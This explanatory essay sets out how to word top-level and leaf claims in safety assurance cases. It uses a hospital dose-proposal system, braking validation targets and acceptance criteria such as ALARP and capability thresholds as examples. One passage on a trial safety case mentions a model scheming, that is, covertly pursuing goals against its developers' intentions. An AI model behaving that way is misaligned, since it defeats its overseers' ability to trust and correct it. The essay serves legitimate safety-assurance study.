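# How general and how specific the claims in a safety assurance case should be

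## What an assurance case is and what its top-level and leaf claims do

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies in the nuclear, defence, aerospace and railway industries write safety cases because somebody has to decide whether a reactor or a signalling system may go into service, and test reports alone are not enough to make that decision.

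Many industries handle the same decision with a list. For software on commercial aircraft, the DO-178C guidelines list 71 objectives, and developers of the most critical software have to produce evidence for all of them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence. They leave the claims and the argument unstated, although some argument presumably guided the committee that wrote the list. In an assurance case, the developer has to write the argument down, so readers can challenge it.

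The practice comes from British regulated industries, and Rushby traces its history through a series of accidents. Nuclear engineers in the UK took up safety cases for plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry was still under an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases there too, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. We can't tell from this figure alone how much of the fall came from safety cases and how much from other changes offshore after the disaster.

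In the late 1970s, engineers working on a British safety case for an American reactor design found no good way to include its computer-based shutdown system. They began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals, but for years people wrote that argument as running text, which was hard to review. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* describes industrial practice before the notation as almost exclusively narrative. GSN, which came out of a University of York project in the early 1990s, turns the argument into a diagram. The safety consultancy Adelard developed the other widely used notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) applied CAE to self-driving vehicles that depend on machine learning, and researchers have since begun to write safety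 cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### The parts of a case and how the notations draw them

A claim is a statement about the system or its setting that is true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the examples "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation" and "Unit testing is complete". A safety team might need years to settle the first claim and an afternoon to settle the second.

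Evidence is the material a reader can inspect, such as test results, analyses, review records and operating experience. The argument connects the evidence to the claims. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues insist on both, because an argument is unfounded without evidence, and a reader needs the argument to tell how, or even whether, the evidence meets the safety objectives.

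The word "argument" has two uses in assurance cases. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an argument as a connected series of claims that should together establish an overall claim. In CAE, an argument is one link in that series, the reasoning from some evidence or lower claims to the claim directly above. Rushby calls a single link an argument step, which distinguishes it from the whole series.

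Claims also need context, which is information that fixes their scope and the meaning of their words. An assumption, by contrast, is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it. In the working group's examples, an author argues that a system is safe by showing that its designers eliminated all hazards. The attached context, "All identified system hazards", specifies which hazards the author means. The assumption is that the hazard analysis missed no credible hazard. If it did miss one, the argument fails even if the designers eliminated every hazard on their list.

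| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A goal, drawn as a rectangle | A claim |
| Reasoning in an argument step | A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram | An argument |
| Evidence | A solution, drawn as a circle that holds a reference to the evidence | Evidence |
| Context | A context element, which a hollow-headed arrow links to a goal or strategy | Not one of the three basic elements |
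| Assumption | An oval marked "A" | A claim that the author asserts without justification |

In GSN, arrows with solid heads point down from a claim to whatever supports it, while CAE arrows point up from the support to the claim. Rushby considers the notations similar and sees a larger difference in how people use them. CAE authors put more emphasis on the written justification for each step, which can be long, while GSN authors try to convey the main points of the argument in the diagram.

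He is less happy with how loosely both notations define some of their parts. When he wrote, GSN users were still debating what a context element means, and he thought it critical that the people who write a subclaim and the people who rely on it read it the same way. The working group warns that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts. An author who draws two subclaims under a claim is asserting that they are enough to establish it, and may be wrong.

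### Top-level claims, subclaims and leaf claims

Take an invented example. An AI system proposes medicine doses on a hospital's adult wards. A pharmacist checks every proposal.

The claim "the system is adequately safe" would settle whether to switch the hospital's software on, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. Suppose the software proposes a dangerous overdose and the pharmacist stops it. That is a failure if "the system" means the software alone, but it might count as a success if the system includes the pharmacist. The hospital also has to set an acceptance criterion, which states what counts as "adequately safe". Until it does, nobody can say how many such events would be too many.

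A leaf claim has the opposite fault. Suppose the claim is that in one test, on one medicine, the software never proposed more than the hospital's maximum dose. Anyone with the test report can confirm or refute this in a few minutes, but it isn't enough to justify using the software on the wards. It doesn't show how the software handles other medicines or patients with failing kidneys, or whether a tired pharmacist would catch a mistake. Even for the one medicine, the result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the chosen test cases may not trigger every output the software can produce. Hawkins and Kelly list this as a standing limitation of testing in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*.

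A case needs a top-level claim, leaf claims, and other claims to connect them. The whole case exists to support the top-level claim, and the decision rests on it. A subclaim is any claim that supports a claim above it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes the resulting structure as support for a top-level claim at progressively more detailed levels. Each branch ends in a leaf claim, which evidence supports directly.

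Hawkins and Kelly build their method on that last relation. They call evidence that directly supports a claim "primary evidence", and they hold that the only way to judge whether evidence is sufficient is by how well it supports a specific, explicit claim. They criticize guidance such as the software part of IEC 61508, a safety standard with detailed lists of recommended evidence. They grant that the lists are useful, but the lists give no rationale for each item, so a developer could produce everything on them and still not know whether it was enough.

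Weaver and colleagues illustrate these levels with a case for the control system of an industrial press. Their top-level claim is that the control system's logic is free of faults. They support it by arguing that the control system meets all its safety requirements and that the software is free of the hazards that the analysts identified. One safety requirement is that the press aborts if the operator releases the controls before the press passes its point of no return. A claim below this one concerns the controller's state machine, which models the controller's states and the transitions between them. It says that the "Abort" transition includes the button signal going false, which an engineer can check by inspecting the state machine.

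The case is shallower on the hazard side, where evidence directly supports the claim that the press can close unintentionally only through a component failure. The evidence consists of a fault tree, which is an analysis of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, and results from tests aimed at the hazard. The leaves of one case can therefore lie at different depths. Authors stop breaking down a claim when they can point to evidence for it, which may take one step or five.

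A claim can also stop being a leaf. Suppose the hospital's case claims that pharmacists catch the overdoses the software proposes, and supports this with an audit of their checks. A reviewer notices that the auditors only came during the day. The author then adds two claims below the original, one for day shifts and one for night shifts, moves the audit under the day claim, and looks for evidence about nights. The original claim keeps its wording but is now an intermediate claim, supported by the two below it.

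The top-level claim also depends on what the case covers. Rushby notes that in a case about aircraft software, the top-level claim is generally correctness, meaning that the program does what the system requirements demand. In a case about the whole aircraft, the top-level claim is safety, and software correctness is one of many subclaims. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that safety is a property of a system and may mean little for a component. For the dose example, this suggests that claims about the AI model should concern things like the doses it proposes for a defined group of patients, while claims about safety should be made higher up, about the system that includes the pharmacist and the wards.

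### What each level is for and who reads it

The top-level claim is for the decision-maker. At the hospital, that might be the medical director, who must approve or refuse the software and will answer for the choice. She will probably never read the leaf claims, but she needs to know what she is agreeing to and under which conditions, so the context matters as much to her as the top-level claim.

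Engineers work mostly with the leaf claims. Weaver and colleagues recommend starting to break down the top-level claim early in development, because each leaf claim shows what evidence the case will need. For example, an engineer who knows during design that the case will need a claim about patients with kidney disease can plan the test before the software is finished. If the claim comes up only at the end, the engineer may find that nobody collected the data.

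Intermediate claims mainly help people divide the work. In Rushby's aircraft case, for example, one such claim is that the high-level software requirements correctly represent the system requirements. The part of the case above this claim shows that the system requirements ensure safety, and the part below it shows that the program implements the high-level requirements. Each team can work on its own part as long as all of them interpret the shared claim in the same way. Several kinds of argument step can connect one level to the next, and in each of them an intermediate claim also records a piece of reasoning that somebody can check.

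Reviewers have to check an assurance case at every level. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a case whose author assigns a high safety integrity level, a grade of required rigour, to a primary protection system and a lower one to its backup. A reviewer might accept all the evidence that each system meets its grade and still ask why those grades suit the hazards. That objection concerns the reasoning between levels, so more test results at the leaves would not answer it.

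In current practice, most argument steps are inductive, meaning that true subclaims strongly suggest the claim above without guaranteeing it, so some doubt enters at every level. Rushby proposes confining doubt to the leaves, which would make the reviewers' job easier. Reviewers would weigh the evidence at each leaf against a threshold, and every step above the leaves would have to be deductive, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim. He admits that it remains to be seen whether this is feasible, and it would be demanding. For example, the hospital could not move from "the software never exceeds the maximum dose for any medicine" to "the software never proposes an overdose" without a further claim that those maximum doses are low enough for every adult on the wards, including the frail ones.

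## Wording a top-level claim that stays short and stable

The medical director who decides on the dose software needs one sentence to approve or refuse. An author can draft it by naming the system, the property it should have, and the setting in which that property should hold. For the hospital, the sentence is "The dose-proposal system is acceptably safe for use on the hospital's adult wards."

The author explains each part of that sentence in the attached context, including whether the pharmacist is part of the system. The author can revise the context separately, so most changes to a hospital's software should not require rewording the sentence.

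Guidance on assurance cases differs on how much detail to leave out of the top-level claim. The international standard allows both approaches.

### What ISO/IEC 15026 counts as a claim

The standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. The current edition of its vocabulary, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), defines a claim as a "true-false statement" about limits on the values of an unambiguously defined property. The definition also covers how uncertain it may be that the values stay within those limits, how long the claim applies, and under what conditions.

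ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the part of the standard on the structure of assurance cases, gives the example of a claim that a memory board has a failure rate below 10⁻³ per year, or about one failure in a thousand years. The property is the failure rate, and the limit is 10⁻³ per year. A fuller version might add that the manufacturer is 95% confident in the figure and that it applies only during the board's first ten years and below 40 °C.

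The standard's own example omits those additions, and authors may omit them too, since a note to the definition lists them only as things that a claim "potentially contains". IEEE's *Systems and Software Engineering* (2011), which adopted the ISO/IEC text of that year, was stricter. It required every claim to contain the property, the limits on its value, the limits on uncertainty and the conditions, but duration was optional. If a claim applied only to some systems or products, the author also had to identify them, including the relevant versions. The 2022 edition replaced this text and has no such list.

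The hospital's sentence contains no number, date or version. The lack of a number is not a problem in itself, because the 2022 edition allows claims about properties that nobody can measure numerically. "Acceptably safe" still needs a definite meaning, which an author can supply in the list of contexts that the edition allows for any claim. Each entry in the list is a definition, a basic assumption or a reference to a document about the system, and one of the examples is a definition of "tolerability targets" for each hazard. ISO/IEC/IEEE also require a mechanism to help ensure that each identifier in the case refers to something unambiguously defined, unless it is a declared parameter or a generally accepted term. Under these rules, the hospital can keep its sentence short as long as it defines the terms in context.

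The 2011 text also required the case's author to justify the choice of top-level claim, because that choice shapes the rest of the case. This requirement is still worth following. The hospital's claim should be about safety because the medical director has to decide about harm to patients. The alternative "The dose-proposal system is accurate" would not be enough, because software can propose the right dose in almost every case and still occasionally propose ten times too much. Recording this reason in a line or two would also show later readers that the people involved agreed on it.

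### Phrasing the sentence

A claim has to be true or false, which rules out some phrases that people naturally write at the top of a diagram. "Dose safety" is a topic, and "Ensure that doses are safe" is an instruction, which no evidence could show to be false. This mistake is easy to make in GSN, which calls claims "goals", because people usually phrase a goal as something to do.

A worked example in the Alan Turing Institute's guidance, *Components of an Assurance Case*, includes the strategy "Use interpretable models" and the claim "The ML model is intrinsically interpretable." A strategy here is an approach to breaking down a claim. A reviewer who thinks the model is too complicated to interpret can say that the claim is false, but can only say that the strategy is a bad idea.

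The top-level claim should also be about the system, not about people's work on it or their opinion of it. Another of the 2022 standard's examples is "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel." Taken literally, this is true whenever the panel is satisfied, even if the panel overlooked a hazard. Lower down in a case, it could support a claim about the quality of the review. If it were the top-level claim in the hospital's case, the medical director would be asked to approve the software based on the panel's opinion.

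An author should be careful about joining properties with "and" in a top-level claim. In the 2011 text, several top-level claims are equivalent to one claim that joins them all, so a case for "The dose-proposal system is acceptably safe and saves pharmacists time" fails if the system saves no time. A hospital that cares about both is still better off with two claims, because everyone can then see which one failed.

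A "because" clause causes a different problem, since it ties the claim to a reason that may be false. Suppose the claim is "The dose-proposal system is acceptably safe because pharmacists check every proposal", and an audit finds that they skip some checks. The reason is false, but the system might still be safe if the software rarely makes a serious mistake. The reasoning belongs in the argument below the claim, where the author can correct it without changing the claim.

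The property can also be too strong. Weaver and colleagues' top-level claim for their industrial press is that the control system's logic is free of faults. This claim is short and doesn't need an acceptance criterion, but any fault refutes it, even one that could never hurt anybody. "Acceptably safe" is vaguer and needs a criterion, but a harmless fault doesn't refute it.

### How much detail belongs in the claim itself

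The Alan Turing Institute says the top-level claim, which it calls a goal claim, should be succinct and accessible, and acknowledges that this makes the claim less specific. Its example is "The outputs of our system are explainable to users." This claim doesn't specify whether the users are experts or lay people, which techniques help them interpret the outputs, or who can find out more if an automated explanation doesn't satisfy them.

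Authors answer such questions with property claims, which are more specific claims below the goal claim. In the example, these include claims that the machine-learning model is interpretable, that users are trained to explain the outputs, and that clear documentation is available. The Institute separates property claims from the goal claim to help people think through what a broad value such as fairness or explainability requires in their own project.

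This makes the top-level claim readable for a patient or a hospital manager, but the property claims then both support the goal claim and define what it means. Suppose the model is interpretable and the staff have the training and documentation, but nurses still can't work out why the system made a particular proposal. If the property claims define "explainable", the system still counts as explainable. To object, a reviewer needs a definition of "explainable" that doesn't depend on the argument that the system is explainable.

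*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other machines that learned models control, recommends a much more detailed top-level claim. The claim should identify:

- the system and model versions
- the distribution of tasks
- the robot's body and tools
- the operating domain
- the authority structure, which includes who may supervise or stop the robot
- the capability requirements
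- the criteria for acceptable risk

The survey's reason is that evidence about a robot often stops applying when the robot changes. Tests with one gripper or payload don't establish that the same robot is safe with another. Labels like "indoor operation" are too broad because they leave out variables that directly affect the risk.

A claim with all seven items would be hard to misuse, since nobody could take approval for one gripper as approval for another. It would also be hard to read, and the next software release would put it out of date. The survey only asks that the claim "identify" these items, not that it spell them all out in one sentence, and a reference to a numbered configuration record identifies a model version as precisely as the version number does. On this reading, the two positions differ mainly on where to write the details down.

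The Turing Institute's guidance already does part of this by attaching two different contexts to the claim "Our system is explainable to users". In one, healthcare professionals use the system to triage patients in a hospital, and in the other, patients use it remotely through a smartphone app. The two contexts would need quite different evidence, since an explanation that satisfies a doctor may be useless to a patient at home. The Institute uses context mainly to set the scope of a claim, such as its users, its environment and the type of technology. If an author also uses context to define the property, the property claims only have to support the goal claim, and a reviewer can check whether they do.

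### Whether the top-level claim is only a placeholder

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the absolute safety claim as a short placeholder for more specific subclaims. An absolute safety claim asserts outright that a system is acceptably safe for a specified purpose. The paper's example is "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments."

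They contrast traditional engineering, where the claim is fixed, such as "System X is acceptably safe", with AI, where they want claims to be conditional on assumptions about the data, the model's capabilities and the setting. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, but developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after they train it. An unconditional guarantee about the model would therefore go beyond what anyone knows.

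An early draft of the top-level claim can fairly be called a "placeholder". A team that has just started on the dose software can't yet list the subclaims it will need, and a rough top-level claim gives it something to work from. The Turing Institute recommends writing the goal claim first and revising it as the work goes on. In its example, an imagined project team changes a claim about the system's "outputs" to one about the whole system because it realises that explainability depends on more than individual outputs.

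The description fits less well once somebody has to make a decision. If the top-level claim means only what its subclaims add up to, an author who replaces a subclaim also changes what the medical director approved, even though the sentence she signed stays the same. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 instead uses "placeholder" for the argument. An author who hasn't yet worked out how to support a claim can put an undeveloped argument under it, and the case stays incomplete until a concrete argument replaces the undeveloped one. The claim keeps its meaning throughout. That seems better for the hospital, but it works only if the context fixes the claim's meaning independently of the subclaims.

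Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and list underspecified acceptability criteria as a recurring shortcoming. Claims that a system is no worse than some baseline often lack a numerical threshold or any statement of whether anyone assured the baseline system. Lee and colleagues don't count the studies with this fault, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

Comparative claims like these can also be unstable. One example is the claim that a system is at least as safe as "the previous deployed version Y". The previous version changes with each release, so an author who names it in the claim has to rewrite the claim every time. An author could avoid this by writing "the reference system" and identifying that system in context.

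### The dose claim worded twice

Suppose the hospital's author follows the detailed approach literally and puts everything into the sentence:

"Release 4.2 of the dose-proposal software, running model 7 with the March 2026 medicines list and with a pharmacist checking every proposal, keeps serious dosing errors among adult inpatients on wards 1 to 11 below the limit the safety committee set in February 2026, until 31 March 2027."

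This wording is precise, and it is a proper claim because it is either true or false. But it doesn't include the word "safe", and the medical director has to read nearly fifty words to find out what she is approving.

The short version is the sentence from the beginning, "The dose-proposal system is acceptably safe for use on the hospital's adult wards." The details go in context entries, each of which explains some words of the claim.

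| Words in the claim | Context attached to them |
|---|---|
| "The dose-proposal system" | The software together with the pharmacist's check, in the configuration listed in record 3: release 4.2, model 7, March 2026 medicines list |
| "acceptably safe" | Meets the safety committee's acceptance criteria, issue 1, February 2026 |
| "for use" | Proposing doses of the listed medicines to adult inpatients until 31 March 2027 |
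| "the hospital's adult wards" | Wards 1 to 11, which don't include intensive care |

The short claim and its context contain all the details of the overloaded version. They also cover the items in the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, as long as the acceptance criteria set limits on both the errors and the uncertainty about them.

Now the supplier replaces model 7 with model 8. The overloaded wording names model 7, so the author has to change the top-level claim, and the approval letter, the staff training material and any other document that quotes it go out of date. With the short wording, the author issues configuration record 4, which lists model 8, and changes "record 3" to "record 4" in the context. The claim and the documents that quote it stay the same. Other changes have similar effects.

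| Change | Edits to the overloaded version | Edits to the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 8 replaces model 7 | Top-level claim, and every document that quotes it | Configuration record, and the reference to it |
| The safety committee tightens its limit | Top-level claim, and every document that quotes it | Acceptance criteria, and the reference to them |
| The hospital opens another adult ward | Top-level claim, and every document that quotes it | List of wards |
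| The hospital wants to use the software for children | Top-level claim, and every document that quotes it | Top-level claim, every document that quotes it, and most of the context |

The hospital has to do the same testing with either wording. The results for model 7 don't show how model 8 behaves, so the hospital has to find out which of its evidence still holds. The short wording saves only the editing, and it gives everyone one sentence to refer to over the years.

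The last row of the table suggests keeping a detail in the claim if changing it would raise a new safety question that the director would want to see without opening an attachment. A new model means asking again whether the system is safe enough for adult patients. Using the system for children raises a different question, because their doses depend much more on body weight and the same mistake can do more harm. "Adult" therefore belongs in the claim, while the model number can go into context. Whether to mention the exclusion of intensive care is a close call under this test. If the director might reasonably assume that "adult wards" includes it, the author should add "outside intensive care".

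### Where context can go wrong

The main risk of moving details into context is that a short claim can keep its wording while its meaning changes. Suppose the tests covered only wards 1 to 6. The IEEE text of 2011 required the support for a claim to cover all the conditions under which the claim applies, so the author has to test on the other five wards or narrow the claim. The author can narrow it in a few seconds by shortening the list of wards in the context. The top-level claim still appears to cover all the adult wards, and a director who reads only that sentence won't notice the change.

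The hospital can guard against this by approving the claim and its context together. The approval letter would quote the claim and name the issue of each document the context refers to, here configuration record 3 and issue 1 of the acceptance criteria. The references need fixed numbers. If the context pointed to "the current configuration record", it would stay up to date, but a year later nobody could tell from the case which model the director had approved. The 2011 text similarly required that people be able to trace the history of every component of a case.

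Authors can also hide a doubtful assumption in context. Lee and colleagues describe a type of claim that holds only under stated conditions, for example that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. Such a claim can be true even if the conditions fail every day. In the hospital's case, "acceptably safe when a pharmacist checks every proposal" would be true even if night-shift pharmacists never checked anything, so the director would learn very little from it about the patients on those nights.

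The context in the table therefore makes the pharmacist's check part of the system, so the case needs claims and evidence that the checks take place and that they catch mistakes. The limit to wards 1 to 11 can stay in context without evidence, because it only states where the hospital intends to use the system. But if staff might open the software on other wards, the case needs a claim about what prevents them.

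Outside suppliers can also make the claim out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that other companies maintain and can update without telling users. Configuration record 3 might then list model 7 while the supplier is running model 8. Nobody has edited the case and every reference in it still works, but the claim describes a system that is no longer on the wards. The overloaded version would have the same problem. To prevent it, the hospital could require the supplier to keep model 7 running until the hospital has approved a replacement.

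## Setting acceptance criteria that make the top-level claim testable

In the hospital's case, the words "acceptably safe" refer to acceptance criteria that the safety committee has to write. Suppose the committee hasn't written them yet, and two reviewers read the results of a trial in which one harmful overdose in 50,000 proposals got past the pharmacist and reached a patient. One reviewer thinks this is very good for a busy hospital, while the other thinks nobody should use software that harms even one patient. They agree on the facts but disagree about whether the top-level claim is true.

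An acceptance criterion would have prevented this disagreement. If the committee had allowed at most 1 harmful wrong dose per 100,000 proposals, both reviewers would have had to conclude that this trial doesn't support the claim. The first reviewer might still find the limit too strict, but that is a disagreement with the committee, which the reviewers can set aside while they judge the evidence.

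The limit on acceptable risk is above zero because every useful product carries some risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which sets out the concepts of risk management for automated driving, cites international guidance to this effect. In its scheme, a system is safe when the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, and acceptance criteria define that level.

### The criterion and the validation target

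The car industry's standard ISO 21448 separates an acceptance criterion from the test used to show that developers have met it. The standard covers driver-assistance and automated-driving functions that can cause harm even when nothing in them is broken, for example because a sensor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk and doesn't depend on any test method. A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. It belongs to a particular method and has a clear pass or fail.

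Their worked example, which they take from the standard, is automatic emergency braking. Such a system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the car behind may run into it. The standard's example accepts this risk if unintended braking is no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Developers then get from the comparison to a test in three steps:

1. They divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The result is the average distance between collisions.
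2. They turn this distance into a maximum acceptable rate, *A*, and may add a safety factor to make it stricter. This is the acceptance criterion.
3. They calculate how far the test cars must drive without a single unintended braking. This distance is the validation target.

The formula for the last step is:

distance = −ln(α) / *A*

Here α is the largest chance the developers will tolerate of a system worse than the criterion passing by luck. The formula assumes that unintended brakings happen independently and at a constant average rate.

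Suppose human drivers have one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres (an invented figure). With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test cars have to drive about 6 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily. If they do so even once, the system fails the test. The developers can't keep driving to improve the average, because extending the test would raise the chance that a bad system passes.

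This calculation assumes that every unintended braking causes a collision, but the road behind is often empty, or the driver behind stops in time. If only one unintended braking in ten leads to a collision, the system can brake unintentionally ten times as often without exceeding the accepted number of collisions. The test distance then falls by a factor of ten, to 600,000 kilometres.

A system can also reach its test target without meeting the acceptance criterion. Cars that drive 6 million kilometres on empty roads at night may never encounter the situations that confuse their sensors. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to choose tests that cover the relevant situations well enough, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer has to check both whether the criterion is strict enough and whether passing the test shows that the system meets it.

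For more automated vehicles, the same derivation gives test distances that are too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to shorten the test and found substantial shortcomings or missing steps in all of them. A developer can therefore have a clear criterion but no practical way to show directly that the vehicle meets it.

### An absolute limit on risk

The simplest criterion is a number that the risk must stay below. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a trial safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share workspaces with people, for instance in car factories, and wants an AI coding agent running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its product code. The top-level claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000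 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

The claim comes with a definition of unacceptable harm: a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This improved on the case the team started from, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model couldn't cause "severe harm" inside the company by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions). That case didn't define "severe harm". Barrett and colleagues took it to mean more than about $1 billion, far more than many customers could accept.

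Even the new definition has surprising consequences. One worker with a crushed hand doesn't count as unacceptable harm, because the definition requires more than one casualty. The definition also covers harm over the lifetime of the products that RobotCorp makes with the agent, while the claim covers harm over the next three months. If the agent writes faulty code in its second month and a robot injures two people four years later, the definition seems to include the injuries and the claim seems to leave them out. Even with numerical limits, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether those injuries count.

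The main objection to an absolute limit is that somebody has to justify the number. The RobotCorp team didn't justify its figure of 1 in 10,000. The team's own list of defeaters includes the lack of a derivation and of any assessment of confidence, as an open defeater of moderate severity.

Without a derivation, it is hard to tell whether 1 in 10,000 is strict or lax. If the company renewed the claim every three months, it would accept a chance of about 1 in 2,500 per year, which may be reasonable for a financial loss but too high for a death. The case also divides the figure among its branches, so the lower-level limits lack a derivation too. RobotCorp could start by working out how much risk is allowed by its earlier safety case for code that people write, which it already considers adequate.

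The gap matters less now than it would later. The team wrote the case to try out a method and to help decide whether to fund more work on the agent. The case doesn't argue that the agent is ready to deploy. But somebody would have to derive the number before deployment, and people tend to stop questioning a number once it has been in a document for a while.

### Precise criteria and directly testable ones

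RobotCorp's limit is precise, but nobody could test it directly. Suppose the company uses the agent for three months without unacceptable harm. An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm in that time, a hundred times the limit, would have the same result 99% of the time. By the formula from the braking example, the company would need about 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or about 7,500 years, to show at 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit.

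A criterion can also be easy to test but too vague or too narrow to define safety. For example, the hospital could check "Pharmacists are satisfied with the proposals" with a survey this week. But reviewers could disagree about how many pharmacists have to be satisfied, and satisfied pharmacists may have overlooked the same dangerous mistake.

When precision and testability conflict, it seems better to keep the top-level criterion precise and look for testable targets below it. Otherwise, the committee would be tempted to define "safe" as whatever the hospital can measure. The drawback is that the argument has to connect the measurements to the criterion, and this connection can fail.

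### Comparison with a baseline

A developer can claim that the new system is at least as safe as something people already accept, instead of justifying a numerical target. Two of the approaches listed in ISO 21448 take this form. One requires a positive risk balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes. The other, whose French name roughly means "overall at least as good", compares the new system with established ones.

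*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that two regulations on automated driving, the UN's Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022/1426, also use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. The review finds no such link in the UN regulation and calls this a minor weakness.

Whether a system is "safer than a human driver" can depend on which roads and drivers the developer chooses for the comparison. Motorways have fewer collisions per kilometre than city streets, so a system that drives only on motorways could have a lower collision rate than the average human driver without driving any better than people do on motorways. The average over all drivers also includes people who are drunk or distracted, so a system could be safer than that average but less safe than a sober driver who is watching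 the road.

Comparing totals can also hide who gets hurt. If a fleet of automated cars halves total collisions but hits more cyclists, it still has a positive risk balance. The review raises a related concern that the regulations don't make clear how developers should address anything beyond net accident statistics. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring safety arguments about automated vehicles, suggests separating "global" acceptance criteria from "scenario-based" ones. A developer who used both would have to show that the fleet meets the overall limit and that no kind of situation is too dangerous.

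Lee and colleagues found that AI safety cases often make the comparison without giving a threshold or saying how safe the baseline is. How they selected papers affects how reliable this finding is. They found 1,235 papers by searching four digital libraries and another 807 by following citations from nine papers they already knew. Removing duplicates and papers outside their scope left 77. They then searched the references of the papers from the libraries and added 46 more, for a total of 123. They scored each paper for quality on eleven questions and dropped the 11 weakest, leaving 112. At least two authors independently checked each selection decision, and the search ended in August 2025.

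The selection looks careful, but the finding comes from the reviewers' reading of the papers. They list only nine studies that explicitly use a comparative argument, plus five that they classed this way by inference, so the finding may describe a small part of the 112. The review also covers published papers, many of them proposals for how to write a safety case, so it can't show how often companies make the same mistake in cases they rely on.

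Their example claim about a system's previous version clearly has this fault. It compares the two versions "on relevant misuse benchmarks and consistency metrics", so reviewers would first have to agree on which benchmarks are relevant, and then on what to do if the new version is better on four of them and worse on the fifth. Another example claim is that the system's misclassification rate is no higher than the human baseline at 95% confidence. This one names the measure, the comparator and the confidence level, so a reviewer can check it if they also know which humans did which task.

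Lee and colleagues conclude that every comparative claim should state its comparator and threshold. This would help reviewers agree about whether the system meets the criterion. It wouldn't show that the comparator was acceptable, which is a problem if, for example, the comparator is an earlier version of the system that nobody assessed.

### Risk as low as reasonably practicable

Another approach is to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. British workplace law has used a similar test since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and ISO 21448 lists ALARP among the ways to justify an acceptance criterion. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the data supporting ALARP come from assessing whether further risk reduction is feasible.

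Suppose that having a second pharmacist check every proposal at the hospital would prevent one harmful dose a year and require ten more pharmacists. Under ALARP, the hospital would compare the benefit with the cost and could reasonably refuse. It would be much harder to refuse a free software setting that blocks any dose above the hospital's maximum. The main attraction of ALARP is that it gives the hospital a reason to switch that setting on even when the system is already below a fixed limit on risk, which the limit alone would not.

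ALARP's weakness is that two reviewers can agree on the risk and the cost and still disagree about what is "reasonable". A wealthy hospital may also find a second check practicable when a poor one doesn't, which leaves the poor hospital's patients at higher risk under the same criterion. ALARP therefore works better alongside a limit on risk. The limit sets the level of risk that is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and ALARP requires the hospital to keep looking for cheap improvements once the risk is below that level.

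### A capability threshold in place of risk

Developers of frontier AI models often have little evidence for estimating the probability of harm, because the harms they worry about most have rarely or never happened. Many use the model's capabilities as a stand-in. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack because it fails at the necessary steps in tests. Lee and colleagues observe that developers and regulators increasingly treat capability thresholds as proxies for acceptable safety, and that these thresholds are often incomplete or context-dependent.

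Providers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the Code's fourth safety commitment, signatories agree to specify acceptance criteria for "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, and to determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They use the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

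CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these criteria as tiers that providers define beforehand and then compare with their estimates of each risk. The tiers have to be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. Two reviewers who accept the same tests should therefore find it fairly easy to agree on which tier a model has reached.

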